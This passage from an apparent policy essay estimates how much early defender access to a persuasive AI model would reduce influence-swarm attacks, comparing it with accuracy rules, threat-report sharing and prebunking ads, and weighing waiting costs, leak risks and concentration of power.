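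Early access adds much more if the new model makes a much better defense possible. Suppose a platform's detector covers accounts responsible for 90 percent of a swarm's effect. A detector built from text samples blocks 30 percent of those accounts' effect, and one built by running the new model on a closed network blocks 50 percent. Suppose also that both detectors lose half their value every three months as operators adapt. One month after the attackers get the model, the first detector removes 21 percent of the swarm's effect and the second removes 36 percent. Early access therefore adds about 14 percentage points, almost 30 times the gain in the prebunking example. After six months, the gain falls to 4.5 points.

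Nobody has measured how much better a detector built from a simulated swarm would be than one built from samples, and if it is no better, the gain is zero. A platform could find out by building both detectors with a model that is already public, then testing them on a swarm that neither was built from.

### What else could defenders do?

Half a point may still be worth having if nothing better is available at the same price. However, several alternatives seem to do more.

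A developer could require its public models to argue truthfully. In the experiment by Costello and colleagues, telling GPT-4o to do so cut the effect of its misleading conversations by around 60 percent. If 30 percent of an attack's effect depends on one developer's models, and half of the operators respond to the rule by switching to another company's models, the rule removes 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 9 percent, of the total effect. It needs no vetting and stays in force after the next release. But it would do less against political arguments, where an honest case often exists on both sides, and it would need exceptions for novelists and debate students.

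**Sharing usage data and threat reports.** Defenders have to find an operation before they can respond to it, and tips like the one that led Anthropic to the Kenyan operator help them find it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic helped found, announced plans in 2026 to share information with more organizations outside its membership. Developers could also let researchers follow volunteers for a year and compare their chatbot use with changes in their opinions. This would reveal slow effects that a two-week test misses, but only after they had happened. The volunteers would also have to trust the researchers with very private conversations.

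**More money** could buy more views of the lesson. Google's prebunking ads on YouTube cost about five cents a view, so in a country of 100 million people, $1 million could show the lesson to another 20 million. That doubles the reach in the starting case and removes 3 percent of the effect instead of 1.5, three times the gain from early access. Defenders could instead use the money to show the lesson again to the original 20 million, a week before an election. If this fully restored the protection, the lesson would remove 5.5 percent, eight times the gain from early access. Real campaigns would do somewhat worse, since some of the views would go to the same people twice and a second viewing may bore them. Money could also pay for more investigators.

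In an early-access program, the developer keeps the model from the public for a few months while defenders use it. Because the delay also keeps the model from attackers, advocates can easily credit defenders with preventing attacks that the delay alone prevented. One critic of the Glasswing Standard argued, in a discussion of the essay, that most of the safety benefit would come from fewer people using the model, and that withdrawing the model would achieve this better. The essay's author replied that nobody learns anything from withdrawing it.

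Both are partly right. A general delay avoids having to choose recipients, and the developer can use the time to run tests and improve safeguards. OpenAI paused some of its work in August 2026 after finding that its Astra model might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. According to Axios, it paused two weeks of training aimed at deployment and kept its largest planned training run on hold. But a platform that needs to see the model in action learns nothing from a general delay. The fairest comparison for a defender-first program is therefore a delay of the same length in which only the developer and a few evaluators have the model.

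A developer could adopt an accuracy rule, share threat reports and also give platform teams early access to test the model. But staff time is limited, and a fact-checking group that spends three months on an unreleased model has less time for the false stories already circulating.

### What would the program cost?

The most obvious drawback is that everyone else has to wait. A model that persuades well is probably also good at explaining a diagnosis or talking somebody out of a conspiracy theory. It is hard to justify withholding such a model from patients and teachers for three months if the defenders' work removes only 2 percent of the effect of attacks that rarely reach anyone.

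It is also unclear when the waiting should end. The Glasswing Standard expects a model to be ready once reports of new bugs become rare. Persuasion has no such signal, because evaluators will always find people who change their minds. The program would need a fixed end date, or a rule that the developer releases the model unless evaluators find a specific danger that somebody is working to fix.

If each organization in the program has a 1 percent chance per month of leaking something useful to attackers, the chance of at least one leak in three months is about 26 percent with 10 organizations and 78 percent with 50. Running the model on the developer's own servers keeps the organizations from copying the weights, but someone could still email an effective set of instructions to an outsider. A leaked persuasion technique also keeps working, because people can't install a patch against it as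 they can for a software flaw.

Attackers could use the registry too, as they could the catalog of strategies by Guo and colleagues. The registry's managers could publish an entry only after somebody has found a defense, and show the rest only to vetted researchers. But the public would then not see the techniques that still lack a defense, which are the ones people most need protection from.

Secrecy also makes the program harder to check. If a developer announces that early access prevented widespread manipulation, outsiders can't confirm the claim without seeing the tests. Evaluators should therefore publish their plan and their measure of success before they get the model, then publish the results even if the new model gave defenders no advantage.

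**Concentrated power.** The critic of the Glasswing Standard expects "trustworthy" to mean whoever established organizations are willing to vouch for. Skilled attackers have strong reasons to learn how to pass the checks, while many real defenders are too busy to apply. A few months is also a significant part of the time before the next model arrives. The author answers that developers can review how recipients use the model and rotate the membership. The critic thinks membership would only rotate among a small set of similar organizations.

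The critic's objection is stronger for persuasion, where the advantage would itself be influence over other people. Reviewing the logs is a good answer if the developer permits only tests on volunteers and closed networks, because a campaign message would then stand out in the logs. It is a much weaker answer if recipients may also use the model to write to the public.
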